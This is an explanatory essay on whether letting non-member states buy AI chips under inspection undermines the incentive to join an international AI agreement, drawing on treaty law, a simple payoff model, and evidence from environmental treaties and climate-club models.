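# Does giving chips to compliant outsiders remove the incentive to join an AI agreement?

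## Chips, treaty members and compliant outsiders

Several proposals for an international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rely on restricting trade in the specialised chips used to train and run large AI systems. Member states would sell these chips only to one another, which would give a government that wanted chips a reason to join.

Suppose a government wants 50,000 AI chips for a national data centre, but members of an AI agreement sell chips only to each other. Membership brings duties this government dislikes, such as a ban on certain kinds of AI research. The negotiators then add an exception that lets a state outside the agreement buy chips if it lets inspectors into the data centre and keeps the chips secure. The government can now have its data centre without joining, which raises the question of whether it would still join.

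### Why sellers can refuse

An AI chip is a processor optimised for the arithmetic of AI. Nvidia's H100 is the usual benchmark, though faster chips have since appeared. To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, which can run to trillions, to improve its output. Each adjustment requires arithmetic, and the total for a large model exceeds 10²⁴ operations, a one followed by 24 zeros.

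The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt the race towards superhuman AI, has published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It estimates that 16 H100 chips running at half their peak speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly four times that many operations, so the same 16 chips would have needed eight years to train it. At the same speed per chip, 50,000 chips would finish in less than a day, though a real run would be somewhat slower because chips lose time exchanging data. Training at the frontier takes thousands of chips because a model trained on a few dozen would be obsolete long before it was ready.

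Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 50,000 would cost around $1.6 billion. Many governments could afford that, but they could not easily spend it in secret. Scher and colleagues judge that intelligence services can probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100s. Governments would also need someone willing to sell them the chips.

Few companies supply AI chips or the parts and machines needed to make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors inside them, and perhaps two or three plants can run the manufacturing process that most AI chips need. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Two or three companies dominate the fast memory that sits beside the processor. These are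 2025 figures, and China already has a domestic supply chain that produces some notable AI chips. Even so, a handful of governments acting together could turn away almost any buyer, which they could not do with steel because the buyer would find another seller.

The power to withhold chips lasts only as long as the few suppliers cooperate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists shared export controls among the options for a treaty, but says it looks difficult to make them robust against a country that later decides to break away. One large supplier outside the agreement that sold to anyone would be enough to undermine the controls and remove the incentive to join, whatever the treaty said about exceptions.

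### Parties, outsiders and consent

A party to a treaty, or member, is a state that has formally accepted the treaty and must meet all of its obligations. A state that signs usually still has to ratify, which means confirming its consent after whatever procedure its own law requires. A state that joins an existing treaty does so by accession, a formal act with the same legal effect as ratification.

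As a general rule, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent, and consent to obligations must be in writing. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (de Anzizu, 2023) sets out this rule for negotiators of a plastics treaty. If a hundred states agreed to cap the size of AI training runs, a state outside the agreement could lawfully ignore the cap. But the hundred can make rules for themselves, including rules about whom they sell to, so they can use export restrictions to put pressure on the outsider without claiming authority over it.

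A compliant outsider is a state that has not joined the agreement but meets its terms for trade with non-members. It will have signed something, most likely an inspection agreement, which it has to honour. But it has consented only to the terms of sale, not to the rest of the treaty.

Taiwan is a compliant outsider to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. It is not a party, but it has stated several times that the treaty's principles bind it, and it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues propose something similar for AI, because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips and its diplomatic position makes ordinary membership awkward. So even a draft that refuses outsiders by default would need one compliant outsider,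 the main chip manufacturer.

Free-riding means benefiting from other states' restraint without sharing the burden. If members hold back from building dangerous AI systems, people everywhere are safer, including people in countries that show no restraint. De Anzizu separates two problems for treaty drafters: how to give outsiders an incentive to join, and how to stop them from benefiting by staying out. Refusing all trade with outsiders addresses both. An exception for compliant outsiders separates the two problems, because a compliant outsider accepts inspections and gives up prohibited uses of its chips, but still free-rides on everything else that members have given up. How serious that free-riding is depends on how much more members have given up.

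### Three rules for outsiders

Members of an agreement can refuse to sell chips to outsiders, sell to them on conditions, or sell to them freely. Free sale gives outsiders no trade reason to join or to comply, so it is mainly useful as a baseline for comparing the two serious options, refusal and conditional sale.

Under a membership rule, an export official checks whether the buyer's state is a party to the agreement. Under a conduct rule, the official checks whether that state has met its safeguards, meaning the inspections, records and technical checks which show that nobody is putting the chips to prohibited uses. An outsider with a clean inspection record would get chips only under the conduct rule. Applied consistently, that rule would also cut off a member that failed inspection.

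Scher and colleagues tie chip sales to membership. Their draft agreement presumes approval for sales between parties and denial for sales to non-parties. These presumptions are defaults, so the agreement's technical body, which authorises transfers, could make exceptions. Outsiders could also still rent computing power from monitored data centres inside member states, unless the members forbade that too. The government with the 50,000-chip plan might meet much of its need by renting.

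The clearest rule based on a state's conduct is in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025), which proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the NPT. Members would not export large quantities of the best chips to any state that a new international AI agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. But the proposal also describes the agreement as restricting the access of "non-participating states". The first description would allow exports to a state that passes every inspection but never signs, while the second would restrict them. The shared list of controlled countries in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* could also include or exclude such a state, depending on what puts a country on the list.

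Mixtures of this kind are common in older treaties. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste forbids members to trade waste with non-parties, but lets them make separate agreements with non-parties whose environmental standards are no weaker than the convention's. CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, lets members accept comparable documents from non-parties in place of its own permits. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer also exempts compliant non-parties. Such clauses can be abused. De Anzizu recounts that wildlife traders routed forbidden shipments through non-parties to make them look legal, until CITES members began to demand information about the authorities that issued the documents. Even if inspectors solved this problem for chips and could always tell who complies, the government in the example would still have to decide whether to join, and it would still have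 a less burdensome way than joining to get what it wants.

Trade law gives conduct rules some support. De Anzizu advises that restrictions on non-parties should mirror those that members apply among themselves, or they may count as discriminatory or protectionist under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the basic treaty on trade in goods. Refusing to sell an inspected outsider what members sell to an equally inspected member fits poorly with that advice. But governments tend to defend chip controls on national security grounds, for which the trade agreement has a separate exception, so this argument probably matters less for chips than for waste or wildlife.

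### Where evidence can come from

As of early December 2026, no AI agreement of this kind is in force. The closest thing to a binding global AI treaty is a Council of Europe convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which does not regulate chip sales and is not in force either. It opened for signature in September 2024. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty register listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026 (Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The slow ratification shows that a state can be willing to join a treaty and still spend a long time outside it.

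After a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China, the two governments that matter most here, announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and an AI dialogue for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). At their November meeting in Shenzhen, the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). None of these announcements sets terms on which members of an agreement would sell chips to outsiders.

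Individual governments do set such terms for their own exports. The United States tightly controls its best AI chips but has eased the rules on some sales to China, including Nvidia's H200, according to a contribution to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, written after the leaders' May 2026 summit. Such controls show how governments respond to conditions on chips, but not how they would choose between inspected access and membership, because there has been no agreement to join. Evidence on that choice is therefore indirect and has to come from theory, draft texts and the record of other treaties.

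### Two claims about the exception

One claim is that the exception makes joining pointless. Scher and colleagues describe being able to make and hold chips, without other states trying to stop it, as a positive incentive to join their agreement. If outsiders can have the same chips, that incentive shrinks or disappears, while the duties of membership stay the same. The government in the example would get its 50,000 chips either way, but would have fewer duties as an outsider, so it would stay out unless membership offered something else it valued. For a similar reason, de Anzizu suggests that plastics negotiators consider a complete ban on imports of covered goods from non-parties, even those that comply.

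The opposing claim is that the exception allows supervision of states that would otherwise go unsupervised. Some governments will not join no matter what they are offered, because their legislature will not ratify the treaty or because they object to its research bans. Refusing them chips gives them a motive to smuggle chips, rent them through intermediaries or build their own chip industry, all without inspection. Conditional access gives a state chips for as long as it meets the terms, and puts inspectors on site. The sellers also keep some leverage over the buyer, since AI chips typically last only a few years and the state must buy replacements.

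*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly argues for making chip exports conditional on safety, with verification built into the chips. It calls this more sophisticated than a "blunt embargo" and notes that existing export controls already make access conditional. This is a good argument against an embargo, but someone who would rather have compliant outsiders join the treaty could accept it and still dislike giving them chips.

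The strongest support for the second claim comes from Scher and colleagues, even though they drafted a membership rule. They write that a halt to dangerous AI development has to extend to all countries, and that one non-signatory that built a superintelligence would be about as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. If that is right, having an inspector in a non-member's data centre is very useful, whether or not the country signs. But the inspector cannot enforce duties that the country never accepted, such as limits on research into better algorithms.

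The two claims are mostly about different governments. The first concerns those that would have joined to get chips and now settle for access without joining, while the second concerns those that would have stayed out either way and now accept inspection. Both claims can be true of the same agreement, because an exception gives up the extra duties the first group would have taken on as members and gains safeguards over the second. The number of governments in each group doesn't determine which effect matters more. Losing ten small members might be worthwhile if it allowed inspection of one state that could build frontier AI by itself. It is hard to tell the groups apart beforehand, because a government that intends to join has reason to insist that it never will if saying so might get it chips on easier terms.

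## How a government weighs joining against outsider access

The government that wants 50,000 chips can join the agreement, comply from outside, or refuse both and make do with whatever chips it finds elsewhere. A simple way to model the decision is to write down what each option is worth to the government and suppose that it picks the highest:

- Joining: V + R − Cm
- Complying as an outsider: aV − Co + F
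- Refusing both: W + F

V is the value of a member's chip access. Belfield's proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, relies heavily on V, because Belfield predicts that states will take part to keep their access to advanced chips, whether or not they agreed with the regime at first. The letter a is the share of V that a compliant outsider gets. At a = 1, the outsider buys on the same terms as a member. A lower a could mean a cap on quantity, slower licences or last year's chips.

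R stands for reserved benefits, which only parties receive, however well an outsider behaves. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists ideas for attracting signatories, including a joint research laboratory and a share in AI technology. Either would count towards R if outsiders could not have it.

Cm is the cost of full membership and Co is the cost of the outsider terms. These costs can be political or commercial as well as financial. Both include inspections, but only Cm includes the obligation gap, meaning the duties that bind a party but not a compliant outsider, such as the research ban this government dislikes.

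F is the value of staying free of obligations that don't exist yet. Some treaties keep producing new commitments after states have joined, and Morin, Laurens and colleagues (2025) call these treaties dynamic in *Using trade provisions to make environmental agreements more dynamic*. The parties to the Montreal Protocol changed it 19 times between 1990 and 2018, according to the study's working-paper version. Some changes bind every party once two-thirds approve, including those that voted against. An AI treaty might change faster, because any limit on computing goes out of date as better algorithms let developers train the same model with less of it. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion to revise such limits every couple of months. But sellers can also tighten an outsider's terms, and the outsider has no vote on them. F is small if sellers are likely to do this.

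W is the value of chips from other suppliers, after subtracting the trouble of getting them.

Joining beats complying from outside when V + R − Cm is greater than aV − Co + F. Moving the chip terms to one side and the costs to the other gives:

(1 − a)V + R > (Cm − Co) + F

The left side adds up what a member gets and a compliant outsider doesn't, which is the part of chip access withheld from outsiders plus the reserved benefits. The right side adds up what a member gives up and the outsider keeps. The burden of inspections that both face cancels out. At a = 1 the first term is zero, so how much a country wants chips doesn't affect its decision, and the reserved benefits alone have to outweigh the obligation gap and the lost freedom.

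A state will join only if joining also beats refusing both membership and safeguards, so V + R − Cm must exceed W + F. An outsider will accept safeguards only if aV − Co exceeds W. F does not appear in the second condition because a state outside the agreement keeps its freedom whether or not it accepts safeguards.

### Two imaginary states

The numbers in this example of two states are invented. Both states have V = 100, R = 10, F = 5 and W = 0. State 1 has Cm = 60 and Co = 45. State 2 has higher values for both, with Cm = 130 and Co = 70, perhaps because its companies do a lot of the research that the treaty bans and its data centres hold secrets.

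| Option | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 50 | −20 |
| Comply as an outsider, a = 1 | 60 | 35 |
| Comply as an outsider, a = 0.8 | 40 | 15 |
| Refuse both | 5 | 5 |

If the agreement has no outsider status, State 1 joins, because joining is worth 50 and staying out is worth 5. If outsiders get full chip access, State 1 stays out. It loses reserved benefits worth 10, but it avoids duties worth 15 and keeps freedom worth 5, for a net gain of 10. If outsiders get only 80 percent of a member's access, State 1 joins, because staying out is then worth 40 and joining is still worth 50.

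State 2 never joins. Without outsider status, it also refuses safeguards, and nobody inspects its data centres. At a = 0.8, it does better by accepting safeguards, 15 to 5.

So a = 0.8 produces one member and one compliant outsider, as does any other value between 0.7 and 0.9. State 1 joins if 50 is more than 100a − 40, which means a is below 0.9. State 2 accepts safeguards if 100a is more than 70, which means a is above 0.7. The numbers are invented, so we can't infer from them how wide the range would be for real chips. But the example shows that partial access can sometimes lead one state to join and another to accept safeguards when neither refusal nor full access would achieve both.

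Sometimes no single value of a will make one state join and another accept safeguards. State 3 is the same as State 1 except that membership costs it 80. Joining is worth 30 to State 3, so it would join if the only alternative were refusing both offers. But it prefers outsider status whenever a is above 0.7, and State 2 refuses safeguards whenever a is below 0.7. The negotiators could solve this by raising R, the benefit of membership, from 10 to 30. State 3 would then join at any a below 0.9, so any a between 0.7 and 0.9 would work. Another supplier could also create a conflict by increasing the access State 2 requires. If State 2 could get chips worth 25 elsewhere, it would accept safeguards only when a is above 0.95, and at that level State 1 would not join.

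### Members lost and outsiders gained

At a = 1, State 1 complies from outside when it would otherwise have joined, which is substitution. State 2 accepts safeguards when it would otherwise have refused everything, which is recruitment.

Which effect is larger depends partly on how many states there are of each kind. Suppose each member reduces the danger from AI by M, and each compliant outsider reduces it by a smaller amount, S. If outsiders get full access, the total reduction falls by M − S for every state like State 1 that gives up membership to become a compliant outsider, and rises by S for every state like State 2 that accepts safeguards.

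Suppose safeguards achieve two-thirds of what membership would. Each lost member then subtracts a third of M and each recruit adds two-thirds, so one recruit makes up for two lost members. With eight states like State 1 and two like State 2, full access does more harm than good, because the agreement loses 8/3 of M and gains 4/3. With five of each, it loses 5/3 and gains 10/3. If safeguards achieve only a fifth of what membership would, it takes four recruits to make up for each lost member. The exception therefore gets worse as more of the danger comes from activities that only members have to give up.

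There is some evidence that states will follow an organisation's rules from outside. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Many states that are not full members adopt its standards because they consider it in their own interest. The standards seem to have drawn in outsiders, but this doesn't show whether states would comply from outside instead of joining, because the task force restricts its membership and most of these states never had the option to join.

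### When safety is a reason to join

The formula has no term for safety. This looks like a serious omission, because Scholefield and colleagues consider risk reduction the main reason for having an AI agreement.

The omission makes little difference for a small state. It can free-ride on large states' restraint whether or not it joins, so including that benefit would add the same amount to all three of its options.

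A large state is different because its own decision changes the risk. Let D be the extra safety a state gains by joining instead of complying from outside. D goes on the left side of the condition, next to R. State 1 was 10 short of joining at a = 1, where outsiders have full chip access, so it would join if D were more than 10. A government decides based on the safety it believes it would gain, so one that doubts the danger will put D near zero, however powerful it is.

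In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models the extreme case, a pause that each of the two leading AI powers is free to enter or refuse. The pause happens only if both join, so each country counts the lower risk of catastrophe as a gain from joining. Each also has a reason to cheat by secretly continuing development. Gan finds that both can have reason to cooperate as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either gains from the pause.

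That cost rises with time. Computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so a country that started to cheat would reach the frontier sooner, and the other country would have less time to respond. In Gan's main example, a follower that needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause needs less than six by month 24. Voluntary cooperation stops being worthwhile for both countries after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the pause would never start. These results rest on illustrative assumptions, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe from development at full speed, a figure taken from a published scenario. But the example shows that a government's reasons for being a member can disappear after it has joined, which a one-off comparison would miss. It also remains possible throughout that both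 countries race, even where both would gain from a pause.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts the United States about seven months ahead of China and suggests that the incentive to join an agreement may also be sensitive to the size of this lead. A leader that expects to win a race, values winning highly and thinks catastrophe unlikely has little reason to join. But *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that joining can make sense even for a state with an 80 percent chance of winning, under plausible assumptions about how much winning is worth and how dangerous the race is.

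A smaller gap between leader and follower gives the leader more reason to agree, but it also makes the agreement harder to enforce. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind but with as much computing capacity as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Gan's game does not include chip sales. For states of this size, the risk itself and the cost of monitoring could easily matter more than any chips an agreement offers. The formula without D better fits the many countries that buy chips but don't build frontier systems.

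### What environmental treaties suggest about the terms

Nobody can yet measure these terms for an AI agreement. Researchers have tested something similar on environmental treaties, which are numerous and mostly open to any country.

*Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) counted the ratifications of 211 such treaties up to 2006. Treaties with specific numerical targets had 30 percent fewer ratifications than those without, other things being equal. Provisions for monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference.

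If AI were similar, governments would mind the extra duties of membership more than the inspections. Co would be low and the obligation gap would be burdensome. Both substitution and recruitment would then be stronger, because would-be members would avoid more by staying outside, and states that object to the duties could still accept the outsider terms.

But monitoring under an environmental treaty is often mild, and Bernauer and colleagues concede that many of these provisions may be little more than nominal. Inspecting a data centre is more intrusive, and Ho and colleagues note that governments may fear that international inspections would give away state secrets to their adversaries.

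A later study also casts some doubt on the reassuring result on monitoring. In *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, Spilker and Koubi (2016) followed about 160 countries and 220 treaties year by year from 1950 to 2000. They classed a treaty as "hard" if it had at least two of three features: numerical targets, monitoring or enforcement, and a procedure for settling disputes. The odds that a country would ratify a hard treaty in a given year were almost 24 percent lower than for other treaties. They got the same result when they required only one of the features. This fits badly with the earlier study, which coded treaties in much the same way but found about 29 percent more ratifications for those with dispute procedures. The evidence that precise obligations put states off is fairly good, but it is still unclear whether inspections do.

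The evidence that benefits attract members is stronger. In Bernauer and colleagues' data, treaties that offered technical or financial help to all members had 79 percent more ratifications, and those that offered help to developing countries had 648 percent more. The second figure is hard to take at face value because negotiators probably write such help into the big United Nations treaties that nearly every country joins anyway. Even so, that figure suggests that R can outweigh a good deal of Cm, at least for poorer states.

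The study by Morin, Laurens and colleagues comes closest to testing a. They counted the countries that joined each of 647 environmental treaties after it had entered into force. In the basic estimate of the working-paper version, each additional provision restricting trade was associated with about 15 percent more accessions. The formula predicts this if the restrictions hurt outsiders. However, the association weakens considerably once the estimate accounts for the combined size of the founding members' economies, and large economies may attract new members whatever the trade rules. The count of provisions also includes restrictions that members apply to one another, which have nothing to do with a.

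Morin, Brandi and Schwab (2023), in *Environmental agreements as clubs*, asked whether environmental treaties give members a trade advantage over outsiders. They found an advantage from provisions that make trade easier, but no comparable advantage from restrictive provisions, which are the ones associated with later accessions. So it isn't obvious that states joined to protect their trade. The data are consistent with the idea that withholding trade leads states to join, but they fall well short of proving it.

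### Governments with parliaments, allies and leverage

The formula treats a state as a single decision-maker, but in most states the decision is shared. A president may want to join and fail to get the votes. Spilker and Koubi found that the odds of ratifying in a given year were about a third lower where ratification needs a supermajority in the legislature, but they found no significant effect where it needs a simple majority. If a government facing that obstacle can accept the terms for outsiders without a vote on the whole treaty, it might choose outsider status even though it would rather be a member. Cutting its chip access wouldn't help much, because the obstacle is a group of legislators who may not care about chips.

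Companies, however, can press a government to join. The members of the Atlantic tuna convention restricted imports of tuna caught by ships registered in non-member countries. According to the working-paper version of the trade study, the ships' owners then pressed those countries to join, and Belize, Honduras and Panama were among those that did. A data-centre company that could buy only 80 percent of the chips it wanted might likewise lobby for membership. If it could buy all of them, it would have no reason to do so and might well lobby against joining.

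Other countries' choices seem to matter more than anything in the treaty text. In Spilker and Koubi's data, a country has a less than 1 percent chance of ratifying a given treaty in a given year. Going from no ratifications in the country's region to the highest level observed raises that chance by about 8 percentage points, while making the treaty hard lowers it by only 0.1 points. *A Comparison of International and Domestic Sources of Global Governance Dynamics* (2010), which covers 180 countries and 255 treaties, also found that links with other states had a stronger effect than domestic factors such as income and democracy. The exception was integration into the world economy, which made ratification less likely. So depending on trade doesn't seem to be enough to make a government join, and the treaty probably has to put some of that trade at risk.

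Imitation, status and loyalty to allies could be counted in R. A government may join because its allies have joined, or because it wants a say in the rules. But negotiators can't easily control these benefits, and if a government joins because of them, the chip offer could look decisive when it wasn't.

Negotiators bargain over a and Co. Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, argues that the superpowers could combine threats and bribes to bring states into the nuclear regime, with bilateral deals supporting the multilateral treaty. Chip sellers could likewise set different terms for each country. If they offered State 2 a share of 0.8 and State 3 a share of 0.6, State 2 would accept inspections and State 3 would join, which no single share could achieve.

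State 3 can see what State 2 got and hold out for the same terms. *The New Multilateralism and Nonproliferation* (Solingen 1995) describes "fence sitters" in the nuclear regime, undecided states that put off a full commitment. A fence sitter gains by waiting if it expects better chip terms next year, and each concession to another outsider gives it more reason to expect them.

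## How each state's choice changes the incentive for others

The comparison so far has held other countries' choices fixed. But what a government loses by staying out depends on how many and which others have joined, so each government that joins or accepts outsider status changes the incentives for those still deciding.

### Why agreements stay small or shallow

A global public good benefits every country, including those that did not help provide it. A stable climate is the standard example, and restraint in building dangerous AI would be another. No court or police force can make a sovereign state provide its share, so an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying than by leaving. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models treaties under this constraint and finds that they achieve little when many countries share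 the resource.

Suppose there are ten identical countries, and each unit of pollution that one country cuts is worth 1 to every country. Cutting x units costs a country x²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. A country acting alone cuts one unit. Members of an agreement also count the benefits to one another, so in an agreement of four, each cuts four units. Each member gets 16 from the group's cuts and bears a cost of 8, for a net gain of 8. If one member leaves, the other three cut three units each. The leaver gets 9 from their cuts and 1 from its own, at a cost of one half. Its net gain is then 9.5, which is more than it would get by staying, so it leaves.

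With three members, each country does equally well by staying or leaving, and with two, both prefer to stay. If all ten countries joined, each would get 50, compared with 9.5 with no agreement, but any one of them could get 81.5 by leaving while the other nine stayed.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, finds the same for costs and damages of this form. Only agreements between two or three countries are stable, however many countries there are and however bad the damage. Ten countries would form pairs, and the average carbon price (the amount polluters pay per tonne emitted) would be a fifth of the efficient level.

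Negotiators can get more members by asking for less. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, describes treaties that every country joins but under which each does too little. He adds that cooperation is often hardest to sustain where it would achieve most, because deterring free-riders then takes a stiffer penalty. According to Nordhaus, Barrett's review of treaties in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) found that very few treaties on global public goods had pushed countries far beyond what they would have done anyway. Those few used penalties in other areas, such as trade restrictions.

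### How sanctions create a tipping point

Without sanctions, each new member makes staying out more attractive, because outsiders benefit from that member's restraint without having to join. If members refuse to trade with outsiders, each new member also shrinks the market left to outsiders. Barrett, drawing on his 1997 paper *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements*, says joining then resembles a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what the others are doing. Every state prefers to join if enough others have, and the number at which a state's preference changes is its tipping point.

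The same states, with the same interests, can end up nearly all inside a treaty like this or nearly all outside it. A minimum-participation clause helps bring nearly all of them in. Under such a clause, the treaty binds nobody until a stated number of states have ratified it (five for the Council of Europe's AI convention), so a government that ratifies early doesn't carry the duties alone. In a treaty with trade sanctions, the number should be high enough that every member is past its tipping point when the treaty takes effect.

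Sanctions also have to be credible, which is difficult because refusing to trade usually hurts both sides. Barrett thinks the threat worked for ozone mainly because members worried about leakage, the movement of production to countries outside the treaty, so blocking trade with those countries was in members' own interest. He was less hopeful about climate, warning in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that strong trade restrictions may lack both credibility and legitimacy. He recommends breaking the problem into separate, linked agreements.

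Withholding chips would probably fall somewhere between the ozone and climate cases. Refusing a sale costs the seller money. But members that ban some kinds of AI research would worry about companies moving that research abroad, and withholding chips from the destination would help prevent it. However, compliant outsiders could host that research and still buy chips.

### Nordhaus's climate club

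A climate club is a group of states that share a climate commitment and penalise trade with states outside the group. In Nordhaus's version, each member keeps its domestic carbon price at or above an agreed target, and members charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. His model divides the world into 15 regions, including the United States, the European Union, China and India. Each region has its own output, emissions, trade and costs, and chooses whatever leaves it better off.

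He tried four target prices, from $12.50 to $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide, each with 11 tariff rates from zero to 10 percent. For each of the 44 combinations, he searched for a stable club, meaning one where no region or group of regions would gain by changing the membership.

| Target carbon price | Tariff on outsiders | Regions in the club, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 0% | 0 |
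| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 3% | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, never settling |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, never settling |
| $100 | 10% | Fewer than 15 |

Small tariffs therefore have a large effect on the incentive to join when the target is modest. In Nordhaus's example, the United States is deciding whether to enter a $25 club that all other rich countries have joined. Joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out if the club had no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off if the club had a 4 percent tariff. Most of the difference comes from the $36.7 billion it would gain as a member by charging tariffs on the remaining outsiders, and the rest comes from avoiding the $15.6 billion in trade losses it would suffer outside.

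Nordhaus stresses that the tariff in his climate club earns money for the countries that impose it, and this is a large part of why they would stay in the club. A chip embargo would earn its members nothing and lose them sales, so they would need some other motive to maintain it, such as fear of what the buyer might build.

The club fails at $100 because the target is so far above what any region would choose alone. If a tonne of emissions does $25 of damage, a large country that bears a tenth of the world's climate damage would set a price of $2.50 by itself, and joining means raising it to $25. If a tonne does $100 of damage, joining means going from $10 to $100. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply over that range, but the harm from the tariff stays the same. At medium tariff rates, the $100 target even produced a lower average world price than the $50 target, because most regions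 preferred to pay the tariff. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if it added demanding duties while offering the same chips.

One of Nordhaus's assumptions fits AI badly. In his model, every tonne of emissions does the same damage, so a club that covers most of them solves most of the problem. He notes that a catastrophic threshold would raise different issues, including agreements that survive one departure but not several. If a single uninspected state could cause a catastrophe, as Scher and colleagues believe, a club of 13 out of 15 regions might not succeed.

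### Clubs that grow, and clubs that never start

Nordhaus asks which states would join a finished club. *The Club Approach* (Hovi, Sprinz and colleagues, 2017) simulates how a club could grow from a few founders, using 141 actors, with the EU counted as one. Members must spend 1 percent of their national income on cutting emissions. "Enthusiastic" founders do so from the start, while "reluctant" states join only if their private benefits exceed the cost.

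The founders have two ways to attract other states. One is an exclusive benefit, modelled as preferential trade among members, which becomes more valuable as the club's combined economy grows. The other is a conditional commitment, in which members promise to cut their own emissions further if a particular state joins. The results below are for a club founded by the United States and the EU. The small, medium and large exclusive benefits would be worth roughly 0.3, 0.6 and 0.75 percent of national income to each founder while they were the only members.

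| Exclusive benefit | Share of world emissions covered, no conditional commitments | With conditional commitments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% |
| Small | 50% | 56% |
| Medium | 61% | 79% |
| Large | 100% | 100% |

The jump from 61 to 100 percent happens because each new member makes the trade benefit larger, which draws in a state that had just refused, until no state is left outside. The identity of the founders also matters a great deal. Without conditional commitments, a coalition of the 30 countries most vulnerable to climate change never attracted any country except China, however large the benefit. Hovi and colleagues assume that all promises are fully credible and describe their conditions as relatively favourable, so the percentages are best read as an upper range.

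Conditional commitments could give states a reason to join an AI agreement without changing chip sales. The leading AI powers could promise stricter limits on themselves if a named state became a full member. That state could not secure those limits by complying as an outsider. But the offer would appeal only to governments that fear AI enough to value the extra restraint.

Sanctions work less reliably in other models. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, study a threat to embargo free-riders when countries differ in fuel demand and environmental damage. In some cases the embargo stabilises a global agreement that would otherwise collapse. In others it is unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending partly on how different the countries are. Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and he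 proposes changing trade law to prohibit retaliation.

Political scientists doubt that states would form such a club. In *Climate clubs*, Falkner, Nasiritousi and Reischl (2021) distinguish between clubs that rally states behind a goal, clubs that help large powers bargain, and clubs like Nordhaus's that use benefits and penalties to change states' incentives. They consider Nordhaus's kind the least feasible. They argue that his model explains how the club would work once it existed but not how states would reach the agreement, and that high carbon tariffs would be more likely to provoke retaliation than to attract members. Of the 24 diplomats, officials and academics they interviewed in 2020, 17 had not heard of the climate-club idea.

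Unger's review, *Climate club politics*, also finds a gap between what theorists expect of clubs and what clubs achieve. According to a summary by RIFS (2026), the Potsdam research institute where Unger works, existing clubs have raised awareness and exchanged technical knowledge, but it is doubtful that they can deliver rapid decarbonisation.

The objection about feasibility is weaker for chips, because governments already withhold them from some buyers, whereas a carbon club has to create a new penalty. Chip-making countries would still find it hard to agree on common rules, and states that lost access could still retaliate.

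### Joining and complying are the same thing in these models

None of these club models contains a compliant outsider, such as a country that charges the full target carbon price of $25 per tonne without signing the agreement. In Nordhaus's model, a region joins by adopting that price, and every non-member sets the low price that suits it best. In the model by Hovi and colleagues, a state joins by spending 1 percent of its income on cutting emissions.

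The models therefore give good reasons to penalise states that don't adopt the policy, but they don't show that members should also penalise a state that adopts it without joining. If the outsider terms contained every duty of membership, the distinction between joining and complying would hardly matter, and Nordhaus's results would hold with "complies" in place of "joins". We can infer less from his results about compliant outsiders as the gap between their obligations and those of members widens.

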